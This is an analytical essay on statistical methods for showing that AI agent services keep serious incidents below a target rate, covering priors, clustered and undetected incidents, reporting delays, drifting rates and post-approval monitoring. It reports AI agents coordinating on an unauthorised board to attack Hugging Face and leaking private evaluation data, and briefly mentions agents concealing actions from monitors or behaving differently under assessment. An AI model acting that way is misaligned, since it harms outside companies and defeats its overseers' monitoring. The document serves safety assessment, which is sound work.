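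Popov objects that conservative Bayesian inference treats every mile alike, and he calls such methods black-box models. His white-box model gives each driving condition its own accident rate and treats the future mix of conditions as uncertain.

In one of Popov's invented examples, a fleet drives 500 miles in five conditions without an accident. The most dangerous condition was expected to make up 10% of all driving, but it accounts for 25% of the test miles, so the model raises its expected future share to 23%. As a result, the average accident rate rises from 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles after a clean record, and the probability that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 falls from 41% to 36%. In a black-box model, a clean record never makes the system look worse. Popov reports that conservative Bayesian inference puts the same probability at 54%, and concludes that the method isn't reliably conservative.

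The 54% is too high. The formula gives that figure if the prior puts 41% probability at a rate of 1 per 1,000 miles, but his prior supports 41% only for rates up to 2 per 1,000. If that is all we assume about the prior, the worst case stays at 41%. That is still five percentage points from the white-box answer, a smaller gap than before, so his objection still holds.

His result also depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. If the mix of conditions in service stays as first expected, the same clean record lowers the average rate from 2.3 to 2.0 per 1,000 miles. A company that deliberately tests in hard conditions shouldn't look worse for it. Popov also raises the more worrying case of a company that collects its miles on easy roads. Similarly, an agent service could build up a clean record by summarising documents and then start making payments, and a black-box calculation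 would count all the earlier hours in full when estimating its new incident rate.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* replies that the method guarantees only the lowest answer among all priors that use the same evidence and the same statistical model. If the calculation had separated the driving conditions, it would have been conservative in Popov's example too.

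The reply is correct, but it concedes much of the practical point, and the paper's own results show how much can depend on a missing detail. Suppose a safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of failure occurred needs roughly 10 billion more correct classifications to regain the earlier confidence. An assessor who does know, and who asks for the worst case over both kinds, needs about 10 trillion, even though both have followed the method properly. The same limit applies to the assumption that outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make Bayesian assessments extremely optimistic.

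Popov also finds the method far too sensitive to accidents. After two accidents in 500 miles, the worst-case probability of a rate below 2 per 1,000 miles drops to 0.003%, while his own model gives 34%. The assumed minimum rate causes this drop, as it did with Waymo's two fatal crashes. An assessor can reduce this sensitivity by defending a higher minimum or by adding statements about rates between the minimum and ε. Without such statements, the method is of little use for a service that has already had incidents.

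### Sets of gamma priors

A milder option keeps the gamma distribution but gives ranges for its parameters. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) does this for an underwater robot that inspects and repairs offshore wind turbines. If experts disagree about the prior mean or the credited exposure b, the assessor updates the gamma priors across both ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

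Disagreement about the prior matters most when the record has no incidents. Suppose experts on the example service put the prior mean between a tenth of the target and the target itself, and b between 0.5 and 2 million agent-hours. After 300 days without an incident, the updated mean lies between 1.4% and 40% of the target, which is too wide a range to conclude much from. After 10 incidents in 10 million agent-hours, it lies between 85% and 100%.

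The window for a 95% claim also becomes a range, from zero to 274 days, and a cautious assessor would require 274. That is still less than the 300 days from the confidence calculation, but only because every prior in the set is a gamma distribution. If the experts could defend only a prior mean equal to the target, the worst-case prior of any shape would put almost all the probability just above the target and a little at zero, and no incident-free window would be long enough to support the claim.

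Zhao and colleagues use sets of gamma priors only for events that the robot meets regularly. For catastrophic failures and other events that it may never have experienced, they ask for probabilities that the rate lies in certain ranges, then compute the lowest and highest expected rate over every prior consistent with those probabilities. Safety standards define such ranges. For example, IEC 61508 grades safety functions by powers of ten in their probability of failure. Serious incidents at an agent service belong with the catastrophic failures, at least until the service has had enough of them that the choice of prior no longer matters.

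## Incidents that come in groups and incidents that go unseen

The windows calculated so far assume that incidents occur independently and that the log records all of them. If incidents share a cause and arrive together, a long record contains fewer independent chances of failure than one would expect from its agent-hours. In that case, or if the log misses incidents, a window with no recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it appears.

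### One attack or seven hundred

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

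A log could record this as one incident or as 700. The agents were in contact with each other, so their actions were not independent. Counting them as 700 independent incidents would make the incident rate seem very precisely measured, with a 95% upper bound only 6% above the estimate. Counting one incident gives an upper bound 4.7 times the estimate, which better reflects how little a single attack can show about the frequency of attacks.

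Even the count of one incident is open to dispute. Sidhu and colleagues list how to decide when a single AI incident begins and ends as an open problem. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that an internal research model drove the main intrusion, while agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, separately copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Under a strict counting rule, the copying might be a second incident.

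The tests ran without production safeguards, so the attack gives little evidence about incident rates in normal service, but it shows how large a group of related incidents can be. About 500 agents on the board did not join in, so the dependence was only partial.

### Counting causes and harm separately

An assessor can avoid the dispute by counting initiating events, meaning the separate causes that each set off one or more harms, and recording the harm from each. In the earlier example, the faulty tool update that led forty agents to delete customers' files counts as one initiating event with forty deletions. If initiating events arise independently at a constant rate, the Poisson formulas apply to them, and 300 days without one show with 95% confidence that the example service has fewer than one initiating event per million agent-hours.

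The number of deletions could still be forty times higher. If the target were one deletion per million hours and every fault caused forty deletions, the service could have at most one fault per 40 million hours. Demonstrating that would take 120 million clean agent-hours, or about 33 years at 10,000 hours a day. If every fault caused 700 deletions, it would take about 575 years.

A clean record contains no initiating events, so it provides no evidence about how much harm each one would do. That evidence has to come from near misses, simulations or limits the company builds in. For example, the company could halt every agent after the fifth deletion. If the halt works, 300 clean days support an upper bound of five deletions per million hours.

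Shared causes also weaken the earlier argument that a larger service needs less time. A service with ten times as many agents gathers 3.0 million agent-hours in 30 days, but the extra hours help only if incidents become more frequent as agents are added. Poisoned web pages might appear once every 100 days on average, regardless of how many agents read them. A 30-day record would then have a 74% chance of being clean with either 417 or 4,170 agents. The larger service would pass the test without having faced any more poisoned pages, and each page could do ten times as much harm. For causes like this, calendar time measures exposure better than agent-hours do.

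### How grouping lengthens the window

Sometimes an assessor expects incidents to come in groups but cannot identify the causes. The negative binomial distribution describes counts that vary more than Poisson counts. It arises, for instance, when the expected count itself varies according to a gamma distribution with shape k. If the average count is m, the chance of no incidents is

P(no incident) = (1 + m/k)^(−k)

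With k = 1, this is 1/(1 + m). Setting it to 5% gives m = 19, compared with 3.0 for independent incidents. The window for the example service grows from 300 days to 1,900. Other shapes give these results:

| Shape k of the count over the whole window | Incidents expected at the target rate | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents (Poisson) | 3.0 | 300 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 349 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 694 |
| 1 | 19 | 1,900 |
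| 0.5 | 200 | 19,950 |

The table assumes that the conditions affecting how likely incidents are stay the same for the whole window. If they change every month, independently of the month before, grouping has much less effect on the required window. A service at the target rate expects 0.3 incidents a month. If each month's count has a shape of 1, the chance of a month without incidents is 77%, compared with 74% under the Poisson model, and the required window is about 343 days. An assessor who suspects grouping therefore needs to know how long the shared conditions last as well as how strongly incidents cluster.

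When the groups are short-lived, the assessor can use D, the ratio of the variance of the incident count to its mean. The expected count needed is 3.0 × (D − 1)/ln D. In the Californian disengagement data that Pan and colleagues analysed, D was about 2 for Waymo and 3 for Pony AI. If serious incidents at the agent service were grouped to the same degree, the window would be 432 days for a D of 2 and 545 days for a D of 3. Disengagements are a weak guide to serious incidents, but the assessor can't estimate D from a clean record, because its counts are all zero.

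### When a clean record lowers confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference can include doubt about whether tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model a record as a sequence of tests in which both the overall chance that a test fails and the chance that a test fails straight after a failure are unknown. The tests are independent if these two probabilities are equal, but if the second is higher, failures tend to come in runs, and so do successes.

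The assessor states a probability that the tests are positively correlated in this way. The worst case puts all of that probability on a system that is just over the permitted failure rate and whose results are perfectly correlated, so it fails either every test or none. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 tests, this system has a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length. More clean tests are therefore no evidence against it, but they are slight evidence against a good system with a small but non-zero failure rate, because even a good system should fail eventually.

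In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor starts out 75% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor assumes that test results are independent, confidence rises steadily towards certainty as the system passes more tests without a failure, but with some doubt about independence, confidence peaks and then falls.

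The same happens with the agent service. An assessor who is 90% sure that its rate is at most half the target needs 149 clean days to reach 95% confidence, assuming independence. If the assessor also allows a 1% probability of positive correlation, the worst-case confidence peaks at about 94% around day 220. By day 439 it has fallen back to 90%, and it keeps falling after that. The worst-case confidence can reach 95% only if the assessor puts the probability of correlation below about 0.6%.

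A few failures can remove this ceiling. A perfectly correlated system would either always fail or always succeed, so a record containing both rules out perfect correlation. The worst case is then a weaker correlation, which a long run of successes is evidence against, so confidence can eventually approach certainty. This takes far more testing than a clean record would need if outcomes were independent, and more still if the failures were consecutive. But if the assessor had thought positive correlation at least as probable as meeting the engineering goal, a few isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero, however many successes follow.

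It makes no sense to prefer a system because it has failed. Failures only rule out one bad explanation for the successes, and an assessor can try to rule it out in other ways. That explanation is perfect correlation, which taken literally means that a system that passes its first test will never fail. Salako and Zhao have more realistic versions in mind. The tests may have been unusually easy, or the procedure for judging results may have missed failures. Checking the mix of tasks and how well failures are detected would address both.

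Early in a record, assuming independence can give lower confidence than a model that allows for correlation, but it gives higher confidence as successes accumulate. The assumption does limited harm when the system might be perfect and doubt about independence is small, because a perfect system would certainly produce a clean record. Worst-case confidence then levels off instead of falling. For an agent service with a 90% probability of being perfect and a 1% probability of correlation, the level is about 99%.

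Assuming independence is much riskier when a system cannot be perfect. After 100,000 clean tests of a system whose engineering goal is one failure in 100,000, Salako and Zhao obtain a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 under independence. A 0.35% probability of positive correlation raises the bound to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher. Agents built on large language models cannot be perfect, so an assessor should not treat independence as a harmless simplification for them.

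### Incidents that the log misses

If the log records each serious incident with probability q, independently of the others, the recorded incidents form a Poisson process with rate qλ instead of λ. The 95% upper bound after a clean window is therefore

3.0/(qT)

If the log records only half of all incidents (q = 0.5), the example service needs 600 clean days instead of 300. In the cloud-service data that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. If automated monitors would have missed all of these, a log based on monitors alone would record about 62% of incidents, and the service would need 486 clean days.

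A clean record can't distinguish a low incident rate λ from a low detection probability q, because the chance of a zero count depends only on their product. A service that has incidents at half the target rate and logs all of them is as likely to have a clean log as one that has incidents at five times the target rate and logs a tenth of them.

The formula also assumes that the log records some fraction of incidents. A log can fail completely, for example if an update disconnects a monitor. If there is a 5% chance that this has happened, a service above the target rate has at least a 5% chance of passing however long the window is, so no window achieves 95% confidence. Even if the chance is only 2%, a clean 300-day log from a service running exactly at the target rate raises the probability that the log is broken to 29%.

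### Measuring detection

A company can measure q by planting test incidents. It might stage twenty harmless deletions on dummy accounts, without warning the people who monitor the service, and count how many reach the log. If all twenty do, the 95% lower bound on q is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%, and dividing the window by this bound lengthens it to 348 days. If only sixteen do, the lower bound is about 60% and the window is 500 days.

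These windows combine two statements that each have a 5% chance of error, so they guarantee only 90% confidence. To keep 95% overall, the assessor can allow each statement a 2.5% chance of error. If all twenty are detected, the window is then 444 days.

The main weakness of planted incidents is that they resemble failures somebody has already imagined. A monitor that catches every planted deletion may still miss an agent that alters a backup or conceals what it did. An assessor should therefore plant several kinds of incident, chosen by people who didn't design the monitor. If any one kind could make up most of the real incidents, the assessor should use the lowest detection rate among them.

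Reports from a second source, such as customers, provide another estimate of q. Because a clean record has no serious incidents to compare, the company must use milder ones. Say that monitors record 60 mild incidents, customers report 40, and 30 appear in both lists. The monitors caught 30 of the 40 that customers reported, which suggests they detect 75% of mild incidents. By the same reasoning, customers report 50%. The estimated total is 60/0.75 = 80, of which the two sources together found 70. If serious incidents are as easy to detect as mild ones, the combined q is 87.5% and the window is 343 days.

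This calculation assumes that the two sources miss incidents independently, which they often won't. Suppose half of all incidents are obvious, with a 90% chance of reaching each source, and half are subtle, with a 10% chance. Each source detects 50% of incidents, but the overlap between the lists would suggest 82%, because the obvious incidents usually appear on both. A second source is most useful when it can detect incidents that the first cannot, as an outside company can when an agent breaks into its systems.

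### Incidents that surface late

The first report of an incident can depend on an outsider, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. The agents were active on their message board from 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, according to *Deviant Machines*. Hugging Face's security tools had combined the first signals of an attack into an alert but didn't rate it as critical, so the staff on call weren't notified.

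A delay of a few days in discovering an incident hardly affects a 300-day window, but delays can be much longer. SBS News reported in September 2026 that OpenAI did not learn until August that a Medicare portal had been accessed on 18 June. An observation window that closed in July would have appeared free of incidents, although this one had happened weeks earlier.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. An assessor therefore needs a delay estimate for the kind of incident they are assessing.

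Delay acts like poor detection for the most recent part of the record. An incident on the first day of a 300-day window has 300 days to surface, while one on the last day has none. If delays followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 170 days, a 300-day window assessed on its closing date would be equivalent to only 159 days of full detection. The upper bound would then be 1.9 incidents per million agent-hours, almost twice the target. Waiting another 170 days before assessing the same window would raise the equivalent to 248 days. The company could instead extend the window to about 459 clean days and assess it immediately, which would be equivalent to about 300 days of full detection. Waiting helps less with incidents that nobody would ever report, which still require an estimate of q.

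### What public databases record

An assessor without access to a company's logs might look for incidents in public databases. Abraham and colleagues tested how well this works for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. They compared 85 months of the AI Incident Database with the state's records. The database had no incidents in 54% of those months, while the state received at least one collision report every month.

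They also used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay didn't produce a significant correlation either.

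The low kappa means that a month without an entry in the database is almost no evidence about whether the cars had collisions, so an assessor should not count such months as incident-free operation. It doesn't measure how many serious crashes the database misses, because some of the disagreement comes from minor collisions that journalists don't cover.

The gap can be far larger for harms that happen in private. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use that there were about 2.4 million such conversations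 in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Those estimates are rough, since they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, and some database entries cover many conversations while others describe a single death. Still, the number of entries is misleading about the trend as well as the level. It rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7. The number of conversations in which such harm could occur tripled, so the estimated share that were harmful fell from 60% to about a third.

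Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare periods because a constant reporting bias cancels out. If a database records 1% of incidents in each of two years, the ratio of their counts is still right. The comparison doesn't help with a clean window, where the upper bound depends on q itself. With q at 1%, the example service would need 30,000 clean days, or about 82 years. Public databases can show that a kind of incident has happened, but finding no such incidents in them cannot support a claim that the rate is low.

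### Incidents recorded without enough detail

A log can include every incident without recording what kind each one was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* calls this low fidelity. Its example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The missing detail makes no difference when the record is clean, because all four versions of the calculation, with and without failure types, then require the same number of correct classifications.

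The difference appears after a failure. Besides the thousandfold gap described earlier, the study includes a case in which confidence drops to zero and no amount of later success restores it. This happens when the assessor knows a minimum for the monitor's total failure rate but not for each type of failure. The worst-case assumption is then that a good monitor almost never fails in the way just observed, so the failure must have come from a bad one. An assessor can prevent this by justifying a minimum rate for each type.

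If the types of failure are unknown, the study repeats the calculation for every possible combination and uses the lowest result. Two failures of unknown type, for example, could be two missed dangers, two false alarms or one of each. This keeps the answer conservative, but it doesn't solve the problem of missed incidents, because the study assumes that the log contains every failure and that every decision is accurately labelled as correct or incorrect.

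Those labels can also be hard to get right. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on the model they use. The same applies when a safeguard stops an agent from deleting a file, since the log records the blocked command but not the harm it would have caused.

Detailed records make such reconstruction possible. In a large American trial of connected vehicles, researchers recorded video and took sensor readings ten times a second, and analysts later used these records to distinguish valid alerts from false and missed ones. A company that keeps full traces of its AI agents' actions could likewise recheck a period that had seemed free of incidents when it learns of a new kind of incident.

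## Incident rates that change during or after the window

The windows calculated so far assume a constant incident rate. An agent service's rate could rise as customers find new uses for it, or fall as they learn what not to ask. To allow for this, write the rate as λ(t), where t is the exposure so far. A thin slice of exposure dt passes without an incident with probability exp(−λ(t) dt). Multiplying the slices together adds up the exponents, which gives an integral over the window:

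P(no incident in T) = exp(−∫λ(t) dt)

The integral is the expected number of incidents in the window. If the window has no incidents, the integral is still at most 3.0 with 95% confidence. Dividing by T gives 3.0/T, the same bound as for a constant rate, but it now applies to the average rate over the window. The rate at the end of the window, or afterwards, could be much higher.

### From the average to the last day

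After 300 clean days, the example service has a bound of one incident per million agent-hours on its average rate. To say anything about the last day, the assessor has to assume how the rate changed. These are the 95% bounds per million agent-hours under five assumptions:

| How the rate changes | Bound on day 300 | Bound on day 400, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
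| Rises in a straight line from zero | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Doubles every 100 days | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Halves every 100 days | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Zero until day 270, then constant | 10 | 10 |

A rate that rises in a straight line from zero ends at twice its average. A rate that doubles every 100 days grows from r to 8r over the window and averages 7r/(3 ln 2), or 3.37r, so it ends at 2.4 times its average. In the last row, only the final 30 days provide evidence about the current rate. If the rate had jumped on the final day, the bound would be 300 per million.

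If the rate rises in a straight line, extending the window to 600 days without a serious incident would bring the bound on the last day's rate down to the target. If the rate doubles every 100 days, no window is long enough, because that bound never falls below 2.1 per million. A longer window then mostly adds early days when the rate was so low that an incident was unlikely anyway.

The average weights each day by its agent-hours. If use of the service also doubled every 100 days, more of the agent-hours would fall near the end of the window, and the final rate would be 1.8 times the average instead of 2.4.

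Lindon and Kallus (2024) developed bounds for rates that vary like this in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*. They wanted to detect quickly whether a software change causes more crash reports or calls to customer support. Their bounds hold at every moment simultaneously, so an assessor can check the record as often as needed, but the bounds are less precise as a result. With their tuning parameter set to 1, the upper bound on the expected number of incidents after a clean record is 4.7 instead of 3.0, and the example service would need 474 clean days instead of 300.

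These bounds also apply to the average. In one of Lindon and Kallus's simulations, the rate swings between 0.05 and 20 events per unit of time. As the record grows, their interval narrows around the true average, but the rate at each peak is about four times that average.

### The power-law model

Engineers who repair a prototype while testing it expect its failure rate to fall, and often describe the fall with a power law. The model is also called Crow-AMSAA, after Larry Crow and the US Army analysis centre where he developed it. The expected number of incidents by exposure t is

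M(t) = c × t^β

and the rate at that point is the derivative, cβt^(β−1), which equals β × M(t)/t. The current rate is therefore β times the average rate so far. If β is below 1 the system is improving, and if it is above 1 the system is getting worse. The straight-line rise in the table corresponds to β = 2.

When incidents occur, β can be estimated from their timing, usually as the number of incidents divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ), where tᵢ is the exposure at incident i. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, gives the example of a prototype that failed 22 times in 620 hours while engineers improved its design. The prototype averaged 28 hours between failures over the whole test, but with β estimated at 0.61, it should have been averaging about 46 hours by the end.

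The formula requires incident times, so after a clean window it gives zero divided by zero. The probability of a clean window is exp(−cT^β), which depends only on the total expected number of incidents. A rapidly improving service and a rapidly worsening one with the same total are equally likely to produce the clean record, so the assessor has to get β from another source. The example service needs only 150 clean days to show that its current rate is below the target if the assessor can defend β = 0.5, but 450 if β could be as high as 1.5.

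The assessor could estimate β from milder incidents, if they are willing to assume that the rate of these changes in the same way as the rate of serious ones. But a small number of mild incidents isn't enough. With 16, a 95% interval for β extends roughly 50% either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.7 would still be compatible with no improvement.

Random gaps can also look like trends. NIST's *NHPP power law* lists 13 failure times simulated with β = 0.4, so the underlying rate fell throughout. After nine failures in the first 3,427 hours, the simulated system ran for 8,444 hours without a failure and then failed four times in about 3,200 hours. Both the long gap and the cluster were chance, but an observer might have concluded that the system had become very reliable and then broken down.

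Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. The models gave different estimates of the current rate. After correcting each model for its past errors, the researchers put the median distance to the next disengagement at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They still consider such models unsuitable for deciding whether a system meets a strict safety requirement, because that decision depends on the prediction made after the latest change. If that change has made failures much more frequent, the model's predictions will not reflect the increase until the next failure.

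Using the power law also requires an assumption about the failure rate after the test. NIST assumes that the rate stays at its last level once engineers stop making improvements. That is reasonable for a machine that keeps doing the same job. But an agent service that passes its test may go from fifty customers to five thousand, which would change its conditions of use when the calculation requires them to stay the same.

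### Why an agent service's rate might change

New users bring new tasks, and a small share of risky tasks can cause most of the incidents. Suppose the example service runs at its target rate until a tenth of its agent-hours go to a new kind of task with ten times the incident rate. The overall rate rises to 1.9 times the target, even though the agents are no worse at their old tasks.

New tools and permissions can create kinds of incident that were impossible during the window, such as payments to the wrong account once agents may send money. The company knows when it grants a permission, so it can start a separate exposure count for the tasks that use it. Changes to the model itself also make it unclear how much of the old record still counts.

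Attackers can raise the incident rate even when the service and its customers stay the same. A service with fifty customers may not be worth attacking, in which case its clean record is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack. Once somebody finds a method that works and shares it, the rate can jump within days. This is harder to handle than a new permission because the company has no date in its own records from which to restart the count.

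*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a long quiet period followed by a lasting increase in deepfake incidents. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software. The adjusted level stayed below its long-run average for five years, rose in March 2022, and remained higher for the 43 months until the data ended. They link the rise to the spread of high-quality generative tools. The size of the increase is uncertain because they measured availability by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, but a forecast based on the five quiet years would still have been wrong.

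Seasonal changes matter if the window misses part of the year. If the example service had five times its usual incident rate during the 65 days outside a 300-day window, perhaps because customers use it for tax returns then, the bound on its average rate over the whole year would be 1.7 per million instead of 1.0. A window that covers a full year avoids this problem.

The people who supervise the agents may also become less careful. If they stop 95% of dangerous actions at first, but a long run of good behaviour leads them to relax and stop only 80%, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 20% and the incident rate quadruples. Zhao and colleagues warn of this effect in self-driving cars, where better automation can reduce a driver's awareness and ability to step in. Fewer disengagements could therefore mean that the car needs less help or that its driver has stopped paying attention.

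All these changes affect how an unchanged system is used or supervised, but the inference does not apply at all to a system that behaves differently when someone is assessing it.

### Forgetting old data

An assessor who expects the rate to drift may want recent exposure to count for more than old exposure. A common method is exponential memory, which gives an hour that lies u hours in the past a weight of exp(−u/m), where m is the memory length. The effective exposure after a window of length T is the sum of these weights:

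m × (1 − exp(−T/m))

This is always less than m, so the 95% bound never falls below 3.0/m. If the example service has a memory of 100 days, or 1 million agent-hours, its bound stays above 3 per million however long the record is. With a memory of 300 days, the bound approaches the target but never reaches it. With a memory of 600 days, the service needs 415 clean days to reach the target.

Exponential memory gives exactly the same bound for the last day as assuming that the rate has grown exponentially, by a factor of 2.72 in every period m. A rate that doubles every 100 days grows 2.72-fold every 144 days, and a memory of 144 days produces the same lower limit of 2.1 per million. The choice of m is therefore an assumption about how fast the rate could have been rising. The method is too cautious if the rate has been constant and too optimistic if it jumped last week.

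### The trap in a discounted gamma model

Forgetting can give badly wrong results with a gamma prior if it discounts the whole distribution every day, multiplying both the shape a and the exposure b by the same factor before adding the new day's incidents and agent-hours. While there are no incidents, each day's agent-hours replace the exposure lost from b, but nothing replaces what is lost from a, so a shrinks towards zero.

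Suppose the assessor starts with a = 1 and b = 1 million agent-hours and uses a memory of 100 days. During a clean record, b stays at 1 million and a falls as follows:

| Clean days | Shape a | Calculated probability that the rate is below the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 97% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 98.9% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The service passes at 95% after about 165 days, sooner than the 200 days it would need if the assessor gave old evidence full weight. By day 500, the 95% credible bound is more than 3,000 times lower than the target, even though the model contains only 100 days' worth of exposure. The method should make the assessor more cautious about old evidence, but here it makes them nearly certain that the incident rate is below the target.

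In *Some Properties and Generalizations of Non‐negative Bayesian Time Series Models*, Grunwald, Hamza and Hyndman (1997) found a related fault in a family of forecasting models that discount the past this way. Under very mild conditions, almost every series that such a model generates eventually settles at a constant. For incident counts that constant is zero, which implies that incidents will eventually stop for good.

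The assessor can fix this by keeping a fixed base prior and discounting only the data. In the example, this keeps a at 1 during a clean record and lets b rise from 1 million to at most 2 million. The credible bound never falls below 1.5 per million, so with a 100-day memory the assessor cannot show that the service meets its target. With a 300-day memory, the service passes after 328 clean days. The base prior never fades, so the assessor should include in it only beliefs that will still be defensible years later.

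Discounting reduces the weight of incidents too. With a 100-day memory, an incident from 300 days ago counts as a twentieth of a new one. Discounting an incident is hard to justify if nobody has found and fixed its cause, so the assessor can keep such incidents at full weight.

### Detecting a rise after approval

A clean window cannot guarantee the future rate, so someone has to keep monitoring the system for incidents after approval. If the example service's rate rises to ten times the target, the first incident comes after 10 days on average. A single incident doesn't prove that the rate has risen, because a service exactly at the target has incidents too.

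Vaccine regulators have the same problem, because some people would have fallen ill without the vaccine. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe a test that American researchers use to monitor new vaccines week by week. Let μ be the number of incidents expected so far at the permitted rate and c the number observed. Whenever c is larger than μ, the test calculates

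(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the count's probability at the rate that fits it best to its probability at the permitted rate. The test raises an alarm when this statistic reaches a critical value, which Kulldorff and Silva chose so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5%.

For the example service, with the target as the permitted rate and a monitoring period of 100 days, the critical value is 2.85. One incident triggers the alarm only if it occurs in the first two days. Two incidents do so within 19 days, three within 50 and four within 90. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three incidents before any alarm often makes the test both more likely to detect a rise and faster, because it saves the allowance for false alarms for stronger evidence. With that requirement, their results translate into these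 figures for the example service:

| True rate, relative to the target | Chance of an alarm within 100 days | Chance of an alarm within 2,000 days | Average time to an alarm in the 2,000-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13% | 49% | 865 days |
| 2 times | 23% | 94% | 662 days |
| 3 times | 47% | over 99.9% | 253 days |
| 4 times | 67% | over 99.9% | 137 days |
| 10 times | 99% | over 99.9% | 33 days |

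The test is good at finding large increases and poor at finding small ones. If the rate doubles, the company will usually have about 13 serious incidents before the alarm goes off. A larger service would get the alarm sooner, but after the same number of incidents.

A company should investigate incidents without waiting for the statistical alarm. Doctors often can't tell whether a vaccine caused a particular illness, so they need counts. A company with full traces of its agents' actions can usually find out why an agent deleted a database, and can suspend the relevant permission the same day. The alarm is more useful for decisions the company might otherwise put off, such as withdrawing the approval or shrinking the service.

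When the test starts affects how quickly it reacts. Suppose the company starts the 2,000-day test at the beginning of its observation window, has 300 clean days, and then the rate jumps to ten times the target. The clean days offset the first few incidents, so the alarm comes roughly 100 days and about ten incidents after the jump. If the test had started on the day of the jump, the alarm would have come after 33 days and about three incidents.

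The company can't know that day in advance, but it can use the method in *E-detectors* (2022), which starts a new test at every point in time and checks whether the data since then fit the permitted rate. If the assessor also wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the method typically takes longer to detect a later change, though the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

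Milder incidents can give a much earlier warning. If they are 50 times as common as serious ones, the same test detects a doubling in their rate after 13 days on average instead of 662. The test period also shrinks from 2,000 days to 40, so the company has to restart the test about nine times a year. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect at least one false alarm in about 37% of years. The warning depends on both kinds of incident becoming more frequent together, so it would fail if a new permission made only the serious ones more likely.

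*gridcp* (2026), a Python package, includes a detector for increases in a Poisson rate. Its documentation demonstrates the detector on gamma-ray bursts recorded by a NASA space telescope, using the background count to estimate the normal rate. A service that has had no serious incidents provides no such estimate, so the assessor has to use the target as the baseline. If the service had been running at a tenth of the target, its incident rate could then rise tenfold without exceeding the baseline, and the test would have no increase to detect.

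Sidhu and colleagues recommend monitoring how the system is used as well as its incidents. In their guidelines, automated monitors flag shifts in inputs and unusual patterns of use, and operators recalibrate the alarm thresholds regularly and after major changes. For the agent service, operators could see in the logs that the share of payment tasks was growing before the first wrong payment.

### Models with hidden risk levels

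Abraham and colleagues recently fitted a hidden Markov model to reports of self-driving incidents to infer how the underlying risk changed over time. They assumed that each month belongs to one of several unseen states, such as a low or high level of incidents, and estimated the probability of each state from the monthly counts. They chose six states to match their six phases, but had only 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. They acknowledge that such sparse data cannot show how many states there should be.

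They also looked for change points, dates when the typical level of a series shifts. Their algorithm found five in California's mandatory collision reports between 2019 and early 2025, and three in the AI Incident Database. Only two dates matched, so someone monitoring the public database would have missed three of the five shifts in the California reports.

Even the shifts in the mandatory reports may not be changes in the incident rate, because the algorithm used collisions per month, not collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues link the three missed shifts to changes in testing during the pandemic and to Cruise suspending its operations, both of which changed how much the cars drove.

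They conclude that such models are inadequate on their own and that experts should interpret them. In their demonstration, the experts assume that a company rarely makes its cars more dangerous while operating in the same area, so they attribute changes in the number of incidents mostly to changes in mileage. That may be a fair reading of the Californian data, but an assessor looking for a rise in the incident rate cannot start by assuming that a rise is unlikely.

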